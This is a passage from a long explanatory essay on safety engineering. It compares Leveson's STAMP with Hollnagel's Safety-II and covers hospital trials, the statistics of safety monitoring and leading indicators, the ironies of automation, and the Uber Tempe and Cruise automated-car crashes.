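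Leveson answers that people understand engineered systems because people designed them. Even emergency services arrange their supplies, radios and training beforehand, and stock exchanges have rules for halting trade during a panic. She adds that if the designers of a dangerous machine cannot understand it, an operator with a few seconds to act has even less chance of understanding it.

She traces the disagreement to two theories that people often confuse. Systems theory, the basis of STAMP, describes how the parts of a whole control and constrain one another, and she considers it the right theory for things that people design and change deliberately. Complexity theory, which she associates with the Santa Fe Institute, grew out of systems theory starting in the 1960s. It describes independent agents that order and reorder themselves without a designer. She thinks this theory suits the weather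 and some communities, and suspects that Hollnagel has applied it to aircraft and companies, which do not rearrange themselves.

Companies fit this division less neatly than aircraft. People design a hospital's organisation chart and electronic records, but staff on one of the Dutch wards developed an unplanned habit of phoning the pharmacy several times a day to ask when medicines would arrive. Such a habit can reinforce itself, because each call interrupts the technicians and delays the medicines further. Leveson herself now calls healthcare a complex, adaptive system, but insists that people still design its procedures.

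Operators also have one advantage over designers, because they have to deal only with what has happened rather than consider everything that might happen.

The dispute is easier to handle if we separate a dangerous state from the many ways of reaching it. A manufacturer can make a feeding tube that won't fit a drug line without knowing whether a nurse will be tired, new or distracted. The design works even against causes nobody has thought of, which is a strong argument for Leveson's approach. This is possible because there is never a good reason to join those two tubes.

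Constraints are riskier when the forbidden action is sometimes the right one. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its software at first prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust to slow down. The constraint was sensible because reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, but the aircraft was already on the runway. Locked cockpit doors protect against hijackers, but in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain. Leveson still favours the locks because hijackers are a more likely danger than suicidal pilots. She is probably right, although she distrusts such judgements about probability in other contexts.

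Medicine has many such cases. Leveson notes that a treatment can kill a patient and so can the lack of it, so a rule that always blocked the risky treatment would remove the first hazard but create the second. Hollnagel's advice to study how good clinicians adapt is most useful here, because somebody has to decide at the bedside.

### Evidence from hospitals

Researchers have tested resilience-based programmes mainly in hospitals, and the evidence is limited. Anderson, Ross and colleagues (2016) remarked in *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model* that the philosophy was clear but people had been slow to apply it. Their project was a feasibility study of whether the ideas could become practical methods.

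The Dutch researchers had planned a stronger test. *Can using the functional resonance analysis method* (van Dijk, Meulman and colleagues, 2021), their protocol, proposed a stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward eventually receives the programme but starts at a randomly chosen time, so that wards still waiting serve as a comparison. The pandemic made this impossible, and wards joined when they had time instead. The researchers also dropped their plans to measure the effect on patient safety and the resilience of staff before and after the programme.

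Van Dijk and colleagues studied nine wards in eight hospitals. They interviewed 63 nurses, doctors and pharmacy technicians, built 17 FRAM models, and showed each ward how its practice differed from its protocol, which it did in every ward. Eight wards proposed or made improvements, but only three had put any into effect, and only one filled in the action plan the researchers had asked for. Most of the wards' contact people liked the method. One appreciated that the researchers tried to fit the protocols to the work rather than the work to the protocols.

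This is reasonable evidence that FRAM helps staff notice and discuss how they work, but not that patients were safer. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether an ordinary staff meeting would have produced the same ideas. The improvements were often conventional. One ward introduced a single hospital-wide procedure for weekend discharges, another wanted a new protocol, and others planned to remind doctors to do things earlier. In several cases the teams chose to reduce variation, even though FRAM treats it as useful.

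Other studies have similar limits. *Room for resilience* reports on six teams in three Dutch hospitals, but the researchers chose teams partly for their motivation to work on Safety-II, so less motivated teams might benefit less. In *Effect of improvement measures in reducing interruptions in a Japanese hospital pharmacy*, Kojima, Kinoshita and colleagues (2023) measured interruptions, which are relatively easy to count. Fewer interruptions should mean fewer mistakes, but counting interruptions cannot confirm this.

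Leveson's side has no better evidence from hospitals. She calls the first uses of Safety-III in healthcare "very promising" and points to the low accident rate in aviation. But airlines also depend on skilled pilots who adapt, so we can't tell from their record how much of the benefit comes from design and how much from adaptation. A fair trial would randomly assign similar wards to an STPA team, a FRAM team or the usual improvement meetings, give all three groups the same budget, and count medication errors for a year or two afterwards.

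### Designing for recovery

In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Leveson also wants people to be able to rescue a system when prevention fails, and she names three conditions for it, drawing on Rasmussen's work from the 1980s. People must be able to tell that something is wrong, get accurate information about the system's state while there is still time to use it, and have some means of acting, such as the "undo" button in a word processor.

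An autopilot can violate the first condition by compensating too well for a fault. In some accidents, the autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it reached its limits, and the pilots then had to take over with very little time to understand the state of the aircraft. Cook, like Rasmussen, wants operators to be able to see how close they are to the edge of safe performance.

At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and the operators lost most of their instruments and the power they needed to control the plant. The reactors had already shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the operators could no longer cool them. Leveson mistakenly says that they could not shut down the nuclear reaction. Her conclusion still holds, because well-trained people who were trying hard to adapt did not have the means to do so.

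Hollnagel spends most of his 2014 book attacking the older methods but ends by recommending that Safety-II be used alongside them, an inconsistency that exasperates Leveson. *DEEP SCOPE*, a framework for designing hospitals, also treats Safety-II as a supplement to the older methods.

A prescribing system that Leveson describes combines both approaches. When a doctor orders what looks like a lethal dose, the software can prompt the doctor to confirm the order and leave the decision to them. The design addresses a known hazard but still lets the doctor treat a patient whose unusual needs the designers didn't foresee. Hollnagel's methods would be useful for finding out how doctors respond to the warning after they have seen it many times.

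## What monitoring can and cannot detect

A hospital that installs a warning about lethal doses needs to know whether doctors still read it a year later. Without that information, nobody can correct the design or help staff adapt to it. Rasmussen made the general point in 1997: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." A measuring channel is whatever brings information about a process to the people who control it, such as a gauge, a monthly report or an inspector's visit.

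### What a monitor needs

Rasmussen asked whether decision-makers can find out the actual state of what they control, and whether they can compare it with their safety objectives. He also asked whether they know how to respond and care enough to pay for it. Adding the need for speed, this gives four requirements. A household carbon monoxide alarm meets all of them if the people who hear it can get out. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, describes how the pesticide plant at Bhopal fell short on each before the gas leak of 1984:

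| Requirement | Carbon monoxide alarm | Bhopal |
|---|---|---|
| A measure tied to the hazard | Detects the gas itself | Gauges were often inaccurate or out of order |
| A limit to compare it with | Sounds below the dangerous level | When the refrigeration went off, the temperature alarm's threshold went up |
| Timely delivery | Sounds while people can still leave | Operators left a reported leak until after their tea break |
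| Someone able and willing to act | People who can open windows and get out | The company did not make sure that known faults were repaired |

Two years before the Bhopal leak, auditors reported that many of the plant's safety devices were inadequate or did not work. A similar accident had killed one person the year before their report. Union Carbide, the plant's owner, was already ignoring this kind of information, and more accurate gauges would have given it more of the same.

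*Safety management* (Wahlström and Rollenhagen, 2014) points out that people also need a model of the system to know what to measure. It divides a system's possible states into safe, unsafe and undecided. Most alarms and reports have only two settings, so somebody has to decide in advance how to treat the undecided states. An organisation that is short of money will be tempted to count them as safe. Alaska Airlines' mechanics faced this problem when a jackscrew nut measured exactly 0.040 inch.

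### How fast is fast enough?

The theories of migration and drift imply a condition on timing. It is an inference from them, not a formula that Rasmussen or Dekker used. Let $m$ be the safety margin that remains when a measure reaches its alarm level, $v$ the speed of drift, $d$ the delay before somebody notices, and $r$ the time they then need to stop the drift. Monitoring can prevent a breach only if

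$$m > v\,(d + r).$$

Suppose that a chemical plant's safety analysis holds as long as fewer than 40 tests of safety equipment are overdue, and that managers have agreed to act when 10 are overdue, which leaves a margin of 30. The backlog grows by two tests a month. Managers get a report every three months, which takes a month to compile, so they may learn up to four months late that the backlog has reached 10. Hiring and training technicians takes another eight months. In those twelve months the backlog grows by 24 tests and peaks at 34, below the limit of 40.

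If a budget cut makes the backlog grow by three tests a month, the backlog reaches 46 before the new technicians can stop it growing. The managers' response to the same report now comes too late. They could fix this by getting a monthly report within a week, which shortens the delay to about five weeks and keeps the peak just under 40. They could also agree to act at three overdue tests instead of ten.

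Better monitoring does not help if the response is too slow. If drift will use up a safety margin in five years, a regulator that needs six years to write a rule will be too late even if it notices the drift on the first day. This comparison assumes that drift is steady. When a second person stops making a check that a colleague has already dropped, the risk can jump tenfold overnight, too quickly for any report to arrive in time.

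### Why a clean record proves little

The most obvious thing to monitor is accidents, but a safe system has too few of them. If each trial has a probability $p$ of an accident, the probability of $n$ trials without one is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians ask how large $p$ could be before such a record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

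If no accident has occurred in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. For example, a surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but 3% would be far too high for a routine operation.

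Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, used the same reasoning for self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, a developer would need

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

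The test is also hard for safe cars to pass. A car that is twice as safe as a human driver has only about a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one that is ten times as safe has about a 74% chance. Failing the test therefore does not show that a car is dangerous. If the car's death rate were the same as that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to compare injury rates.

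The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people. By the blog's figures, counting deaths makes human drivers look about 9% worse than they are, and correcting this would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 300 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This affects their estimates in the billions of miles, but not the 275 million figure, which comes from an exact formula.

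A more serious objection is that the bound leaves out what people already knew. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend combining the clean record with earlier evidence, for instance from similar operations, and warn that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when people use them in later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the caution compounds when people combine several risks. Suppose a plant has gone 300 days without any of ten kinds of accident. The bound for each kind is 1% a day, and adding them gives 10%. But the bound for all ten together, calculated directly, is still 1%, because none of them happened in those 300 days.

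Earlier evidence is useful only if the system is still the same, and drift may have changed it. The 3/n rule also depends on this, because it assumes that $p$ stays constant. If an airline has doubled its maintenance intervals, flights before the change provide little evidence about the current risk, and the count of trials should start again.

Monitoring can refute a claim that failures are rare much more easily than it can confirm one. According to Leveson, engineers had assumed that the lithium batteries of the Boeing 787 would fail once in 10 million flight hours, but two failures occurred in the first 52,000. If the assumption had been right, the chance of at least two failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. The two failures were therefore enough to refute the estimate, but 52,000 hours without a failure would have been far too few to confirm it.

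### Incident reports

Since accidents are rare, many industries collect reports of incidents, the smaller events that could have become accidents. This works if incidents and accidents have the same causes. Dekker thinks their causes differ in very safe systems, such as Western airlines: "incidents do not precede accidents. Normal work does." He quotes René Amalberti, a French safety researcher, who argued that accidents in such systems come from combinations of factors, none of which could cause even a serious incident alone. The separate factors look harmless, so nobody reports them.

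Dekker adds that an excellent reporting culture would not solve this. The mechanic who last greased the Alaska Airlines jackscrew wore a head lamp because he often did the job in the dark. He could have felt free to report problems and still not have thought of working in the dark as one.

The 2002 mid-air collision over southern Germany supports Dekker. The designers of the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, expected two air traffic controllers to be on duty and airlines to train pilots to obey TCAS if it contradicted a controller. Leveson reports that the Swiss control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night for some time, and that one of the airlines had long failed to give the training. Neither practice would have seemed like an incident to the people who worked that way every day.

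Some accidents do have a clear predecessor. The cargo door that opened over Windsor in 1972 failed in almost the same way as the one that caused the Paris crash 21 months later. Dekker could reply that aviation was not yet very safe in the 1970s. He would find it harder to dismiss the American incident database that led manufacturers to change confusing cockpits.

Effective reporting would also produce Amalberti's pattern. Suppose an accident can happen in 100 ways, 80 of which produce incidents first. If airlines use the reports to eliminate nine-tenths of those 80, then 8 remain, along with the 20 that never gave a warning. About 71% of the remaining accidents will come without a prior incident, even though reporting has removed 72 of the original 100 ways for an accident to happen.

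This example is consistent with Dekker's claim that incident reports are of doubtful value for making *even greater* progress. Airlines still have reason to collect them, because the old dangers might return if they stopped. The cases on both sides are too few to show how often accidents have predecessors. That would require counting accidents with and without earlier reports, as well as similar reports that no accident followed.

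People also don't report everything, and an analyst who looks only at reports learns only about things that have already happened. An analyst could easily have found the Swiss night shift by checking the duty roster.

### Injury rates and Texas City

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The refinery had a low rate of personal injuries, and the US Chemical Safety Board found that relying on this rate had misled BP about the danger.

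Injury rates mostly measure falls, cuts and strained backs. Companies call preventing these injuries "personal safety" and keeping dangerous chemicals under control "process safety". Injury rates can fall while process safety gets worse. Suppose a refinery has 50 injuries a year and a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an explosion. Its managers require gloves and mark wet floors, and injuries fall to 25 a year. They also postpone repairs to instruments, which raises the annual chance of an explosion to 1 in 100.

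The refinery's operators were also looking at a measurement that could not show them the dangerous condition. Leveson notes that they believed the liquid in the unit was below its limit, and that there were no sensors above the maximum fill level. When the liquid rose above that level, the operators could not see by how much.

BP had reason to know that concentrating on personal injuries could make a company feel falsely safe. Investigators of earlier accidents at its Grangemouth site in Scotland had warned of this in August 2003, 19 months before the Texas City explosion, and had recommended separate indicators for major hazards. In the trade magazine Control, Leveson describes the confusion between personal and process safety as pervasive in industry.

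Injury rates are still useful for the hazards they measure. Rasmussen distinguished three situations. Where accidents are frequent and small, as on a building site, a company can judge its safety by counting them. Where they are larger and less frequent, as with hotel fires and train collisions, people learn from each accident and then monitor the defences against it. For disasters such as nuclear meltdowns, society cannot wait to learn from accidents, so staff have to monitor whether the assumptions behind the design still hold.

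Testing each barrier separately avoids much of the problem with clean records. Suppose a plant relies on three independent barriers, each of which fails once in 100 demands, so that all three fail together once in a million. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need three million demands without an accident to confirm the combined failure rate directly, but only 300 successful tests of each barrier to confirm its individual rate. They still have to show that the barriers are independent, which testing them one at a time cannot do.

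### Monitoring the assumptions

A leading indicator is a measurement meant to show that risk is rising before a loss occurs. Chemical companies commonly use the maintenance backlog, small leaks, equipment failures and staff surveys. Leveson thinks that decades of searching for a few indicators that suit every company have achieved little. Collecting more data does not solve the problem either. Before the loss of *Columbia*, NASA's shuttle programme collected 600 measurements a month, and none of them helped predict the accident.

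Her alternative, in research that BP partly funded, adapts a method RAND developed for US Army planners. Engineers list the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and watch for signs that any has stopped being true. For each indicator, they write down the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what that person must do if it no longer holds.

TCAS is her main example. Its designers assumed two aircraft would never approach each other horizontally at more than 1,200 knots, because each could fly at up to 600. They assumed there would be no more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. They also assumed every aircraft would carry a working transponder, a radio that reports its position and height, because TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without one. Faster aircraft, busier skies or a new kind of drone could make these assumptions false even if TCAS itself had no fault.

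Some assumptions need regular checks. Others need a "signpost", Leveson's term for a foreseeable change that should trigger a new analysis, such as a decision to let aircraft fly closer together. Before the collision in Germany, a suitable programme would have checked how many controllers were on duty at night and what airlines taught their pilots, without anybody having to predict a collision.

An early version of the method produced a list of 250 risks for a new safety authority at NASA, though most did not need continual monitoring. To decide what to include, Leveson asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She then ranks the indicators by how bad the consequences would be. This avoids inventing probabilities, but she concedes that plausibility is a stand-in for likelihood. For example, she excludes a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which is possible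 but extremely unlikely. A company with money for only 20 checks would have to make many finer judgements about likelihood.

Ioannis Dokas and colleagues added steps for identifying warning signs to STPA and tried the extended method at a drinking-water plant, where they found signs that people had missed. Leveson reports that they identified 43 signs, only six of which staff were already using. Managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to adopt. This is good evidence that the method is practical and produces useful suggestions. But the trial did not test whether the signs predict contaminated water, and the staff rejected or postponed most of them.

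It is difficult to test whether indicators predict major accidents because such accidents are rare, which is also why a clean record proves little. Suppose that researchers follow 1,000 plants for ten years. Half have bad indicators and a true accident rate of 2 in 1,000 a year, and half have good indicators and half that rate. The researchers should expect about 10 accidents in the first group and 5 in the second. Even if the indicators had no predictive value, a split at least this uneven in the expected direction would occur about 15% of the time, so ten thousand plant-years of data would not settle the question. Researchers could get an answer sooner by testing whether the indicators predict something more common, such as a serious leak or an automatic shutdown, but they would then have to show that those events lead to disasters.

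### How monitoring decays

Alarms for rare events are usually false, and people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Suppose that 10 plants in 1,000 are heading for an accident. An indicator correctly flags 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 plants, so only about 15% of its warnings are correct. A manager who has investigated several warnings and found nothing will be tempted to ignore the next one.

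People tend to explain away warnings that threaten a deadline, even correct ones. Leveson calls this defensive avoidance. She recommends agreeing on the response before an alarm goes off, so that people have less room to argue about whether it is serious. This is sensible, but she supports it with general findings about bias and reports no trial of the remedy. Agreeing on a response would also not reduce the number of false alarms. For that, staff need an easy second check, such as the repeat test a doctor runs before operating.

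Setting a target for a measure can make the measure less reliable. If a manager's bonus depends on having few overdue tests, the easiest way to earn it is to extend the due dates. The backlog then disappears from the report while the equipment goes untested for longer. A prize for a month without injuries gives people a reason to hide a cut hand. One defence is to compare the figure with something harder to adjust, such as the date of the last test or the hospital's records. This checking adds to what Collingridge called the monitoring cost, and nobody will do it for hundreds of indicators.

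Monitors may also depend on the people they watch. Shipowners influenced the societies that certified their ships, and the regulator's inspector at Alaska Airlines relied on a recommendation that the industry had helped to write. Leveson advises giving responsibility for monitoring to an independent organisation, because project managers have schedules to keep. Rasmussen describes a different safeguard, requiring companies to show their safety documents to regulators, local officials, workers and neighbours. Workers and neighbours have a strong reason to care about what the documents contain, but they may need help to understand them.

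The best evidence for regular outside checks is the record of the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, though audits were only one part of the programme. After *Columbia*, NASA tried to make its safety decisions more independent by setting up a technical authority that could refuse exceptions to safety requirements. The analysts who studied the plan saw that this independence could cause a problem if reviews took too long, because engineers under pressure would find ways around them and the authority would keep its formal powers while losing touch with the work. Leveson suggests measuring how long the reviews take. If the time rises, somebody should find out why before engineers stop asking for approval.

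## Automated driving, with and without a human supervisor

A person who supervises an automated machine has to notice when it goes wrong and then take over. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is often harder than doing the whole job by hand, even though the machine does nearly all the work. Most of her examples came from industrial plants and aircraft.

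Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including rare and difficult cases that the operator is out of practice at handling. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. A former expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency has no time to do this.

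Bainbridge also found it ironic that a company installs a computer because it does a job better than a person, and then asks a person to check that the computer is doing the job properly. Operators get the least practice on systems that hardly ever fail, so she thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training.

Her remedies included simulator practice and a short period of manual control in every shift. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

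### Watching and taking over

Bainbridge exaggerated when she called it "humanly impossible" to keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She relied on experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s, in which participants watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or slightly more in each later one. This is a clear decline, but they still caught nearly three-quarters.

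Mackworth's double steps came about 24 times an hour, far more often than a good automated car makes a dangerous mistake. Later research, which accident investigators at the NTSB reviewed after a crash in Tempe, Arizona, found that people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails. This reduces the benefit of making a car more reliable. In an invented example, a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of them, so one gets through every 1,000 hours. Engineers then make the car ten times as reliable, but the supervisor, who now has little to do, catches only half of its mistakes. One now gets through every 2,000 hours, which is half the earlier rate.

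After noticing a problem, a driver still has to take back control. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took back control of an automated car on a motorway when it asked them to. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. These drivers were under no time pressure, and people react faster in an emergency, but a warning designed to give the typical driver enough time may still be much too short for the slowest.

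Drivers can also crash while looking straight at the danger. In a 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an object in its lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road, yet 21 of them, or 28%, hit the object. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with it, which a camera that checks where a supervisor is looking would not have detected.

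### What the car in Tempe detected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system added. A supervisor, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, was sitting in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did:

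| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
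| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an emergency, but the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; the car plans to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, as she walked steadily across the road from left to right. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted that she would travel along the traffic lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. In Leveson's terms, the process model was wrong, although the measurements were good enough to correct it.

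The software also had no provision for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crosswalk, unless it tracked them continuously as pedestrians. Uber trained its operators to look out for such people, and operators said they met them routinely, but the software's path predictions did not use this knowledge.

### Brakes that did not act

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking force that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm, without warning the operator. If it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

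The one-second delay is the best-known detail of the crash, but removing it would have achieved little by itself. When the delay began, the car was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) and was roughly 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Uber's software let deceleration increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If the car had begun braking at once under that limit, it would have reached Herzberg after a time $t$ given by

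$$19.3t - \frac{5}{6}t^3 = 22.3,$$

which is about 1.24 seconds. Its speed would then have been about 35 mph instead of the actual 39. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20. With that setting and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, which is far more survivable. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that the delay and the slow build-up of braking have to be considered together.

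The software also lost time earlier because it discarded an object's history whenever the classification changed. Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept that history. In the simulation, the car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, braked and avoided the crash.

The Volvo also came from the factory with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. Uber and Volvo had two technical reasons for this: the two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But a British research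 centre tested the same model on a closed course with a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

Uber had solved the technical problem by December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority and left Volvo's system on. If Uber had done this before testing on public roads, it would have had a safeguard that did not depend on its own software or on the operator.

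### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car. One watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, were using two people when Fortune (2019) compared them.

The operator in Tempe had driven the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a performance award. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She had put it at the bottom of the centre console, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On her first lap she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Just before the crash she looked down for about five seconds, then looked up one second before impact.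 The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

A second person might well have helped. If two people each look away 34% of the time, independently, both are looking away at the same time about 12% of the time. Real operators' attention would not be independent, and one of them had a laptop to attend to, but few operators would watch television with a colleague beside them.

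The decision fits Rasmussen's account of migration well. The benefit was obvious, because Uber could test more cars with the same staff, but the risk depended on safeguards that other people controlled. Some engineers had suppressed emergency braking on the assumption that an attentive operator would step in, and the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off. Managers then gave that operator more to do and removed the only person who could see what she was doing, although each of these changes relied on her as the backup.

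### What the company and the state could see

Uber could monitor its operators through a camera facing the driver's seat in every car, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. The true number was probably higher, since the checks were so sporadic. Uber retrained nine of the 18 and dismissed the other nine. It treated the cases as individual offences, but they should have led it to ask whether operators in general could stay attentive.

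Uber's crash record was less informative. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. These reports gave little reason to expect that the car would run into a pedestrian. The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, for a total of about 560,000 miles, but human drivers would also cover that distance without a death more than 99% of the time.

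Uber's testing division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no one working full-time on the safety of its road tests. The head of operations, who was responsible for getting the testing done, also had the duties of a safety manager.

Arizona's rules did not make up for this. From 2015 the state let companies test automated cars without applying, as long as somebody inside or outside the car could direct its movement if necessary. An order issued 17 days before the crash required companies testing with nobody in the car to send a written statement, but the state had no process for checking it. Uber did not have to send one because it had an operator in each car. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited companies to publish safety self-assessments but neither required nor approved them. Neither regulator had a feedback loop through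 which it could have learned about the disabled brakes or the missing second operator.

### Several analyses of one crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, Herzberg's crossing where there was no crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Researchers who applied sociotechnical methods to the crash used a similar set of facts but did not treat the operator's failure as the main cause.

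In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues tried eight methods on the crash. They judged that only AcciMap and CAST, Leveson's procedure for investigating accidents, covered every level from the equipment up to government, and they recommended AcciMap. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon credit AcciMap with shifting attention from the driver and pedestrian to wider influences.

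That recommendation needs some caution. The researchers took two of their four sets of criteria from Rasmussen, who invented AcciMap, and they admit that its good score on one of them is perhaps unsurprising. They rated its practicality from their own experience. They also concede that AcciMap could not show work migrating from safe to unsafe over time. This is a serious gap for a crash that followed several months of the company reducing its safeguards. A diagram can include the removal of the second operator, but it does not show that engineers already depended on the person who remained.

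Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, coded 48 investigation reports, company documents and news articles, and sorted the sources of risk into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people knew) and cultural. He found that Uber could put new software on public roads without a defined set of track tests, and that staff who saw a danger had no power to halt testing. He also says Uber chose Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California had revoked its licences. Some of his other points, such as the pressure that operators reportedly felt to drive more miles, rest on journalism and are less certain.

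None of these analyses explains the crash by the operator's distraction alone. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers studied the same company and used much of the same evidence. The analyses also differ in purpose. The NTSB ranks causes and addresses each recommendation to a named body, Stanton and colleagues wanted a method that investigators could use on other crashes, and Macrae wanted categories that would apply to other AI systems. He based his categories on one accident, so only further cases can show whether they are the right ones.

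In a CAST analysis, an investigator would ask which controller was responsible for responding to an emergency that lasted 1.2 seconds. The software left the response to the operator, but the alarm gave her only a fifth of a second to react. Even the fastest driver in the simulator experiment needed about two seconds. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that failures this quick require an automatic response.

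Researchers can also fill in an AcciMap's upper levels with plausible guesses. The *RCIP Feasibility Study*, from a British trial of AcciMap on road collisions, asks analysts to state clearly what they don't know, so readers can tell which recommendations rest on evidence and which on expert judgement.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the operator of an automated system may be blamed for an accident despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the operator may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

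The legal aftermath in Tempe fits her description. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

The case only partly fits Elish's term, however. The operator had far more control than the term suggests, since she could have put the phone away. Uber also faced consequences. It stopped road tests everywhere the day after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later, and it did not return to public roads until December.

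Herzberg's death is also weaker evidence for Bainbridge's theory than the NTSB implies. The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine that seems to work well. But the operator took out her phone about 15 minutes before the drive began, so she did not lose focus after half an hour of trying to pay attention. Complacency may explain why she felt safe doing this. The strongest argument for blaming the system is that the company knew operators used their phones, had cameras that could catch them, and still relied on one person's attention as its last defence.

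### Cruise and the second movement

If people supervise automated cars poorly, a company can try to build a car that needs no supervisor. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On the night of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. The other car's driver fled.

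The software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and it did not detect the person under the car. The safe action after this impact was to stay still, although pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, and city officials had been complaining about driverless cars that stopped in traffic. In the terms of STPA, Leveson's hazard-analysis procedure, the command to pull over was correct in one context and unsafe in another, and the software's process model did not distinguish them. A human driver might also have hit the woman, but would probably have got out or at least waited before moving the car.

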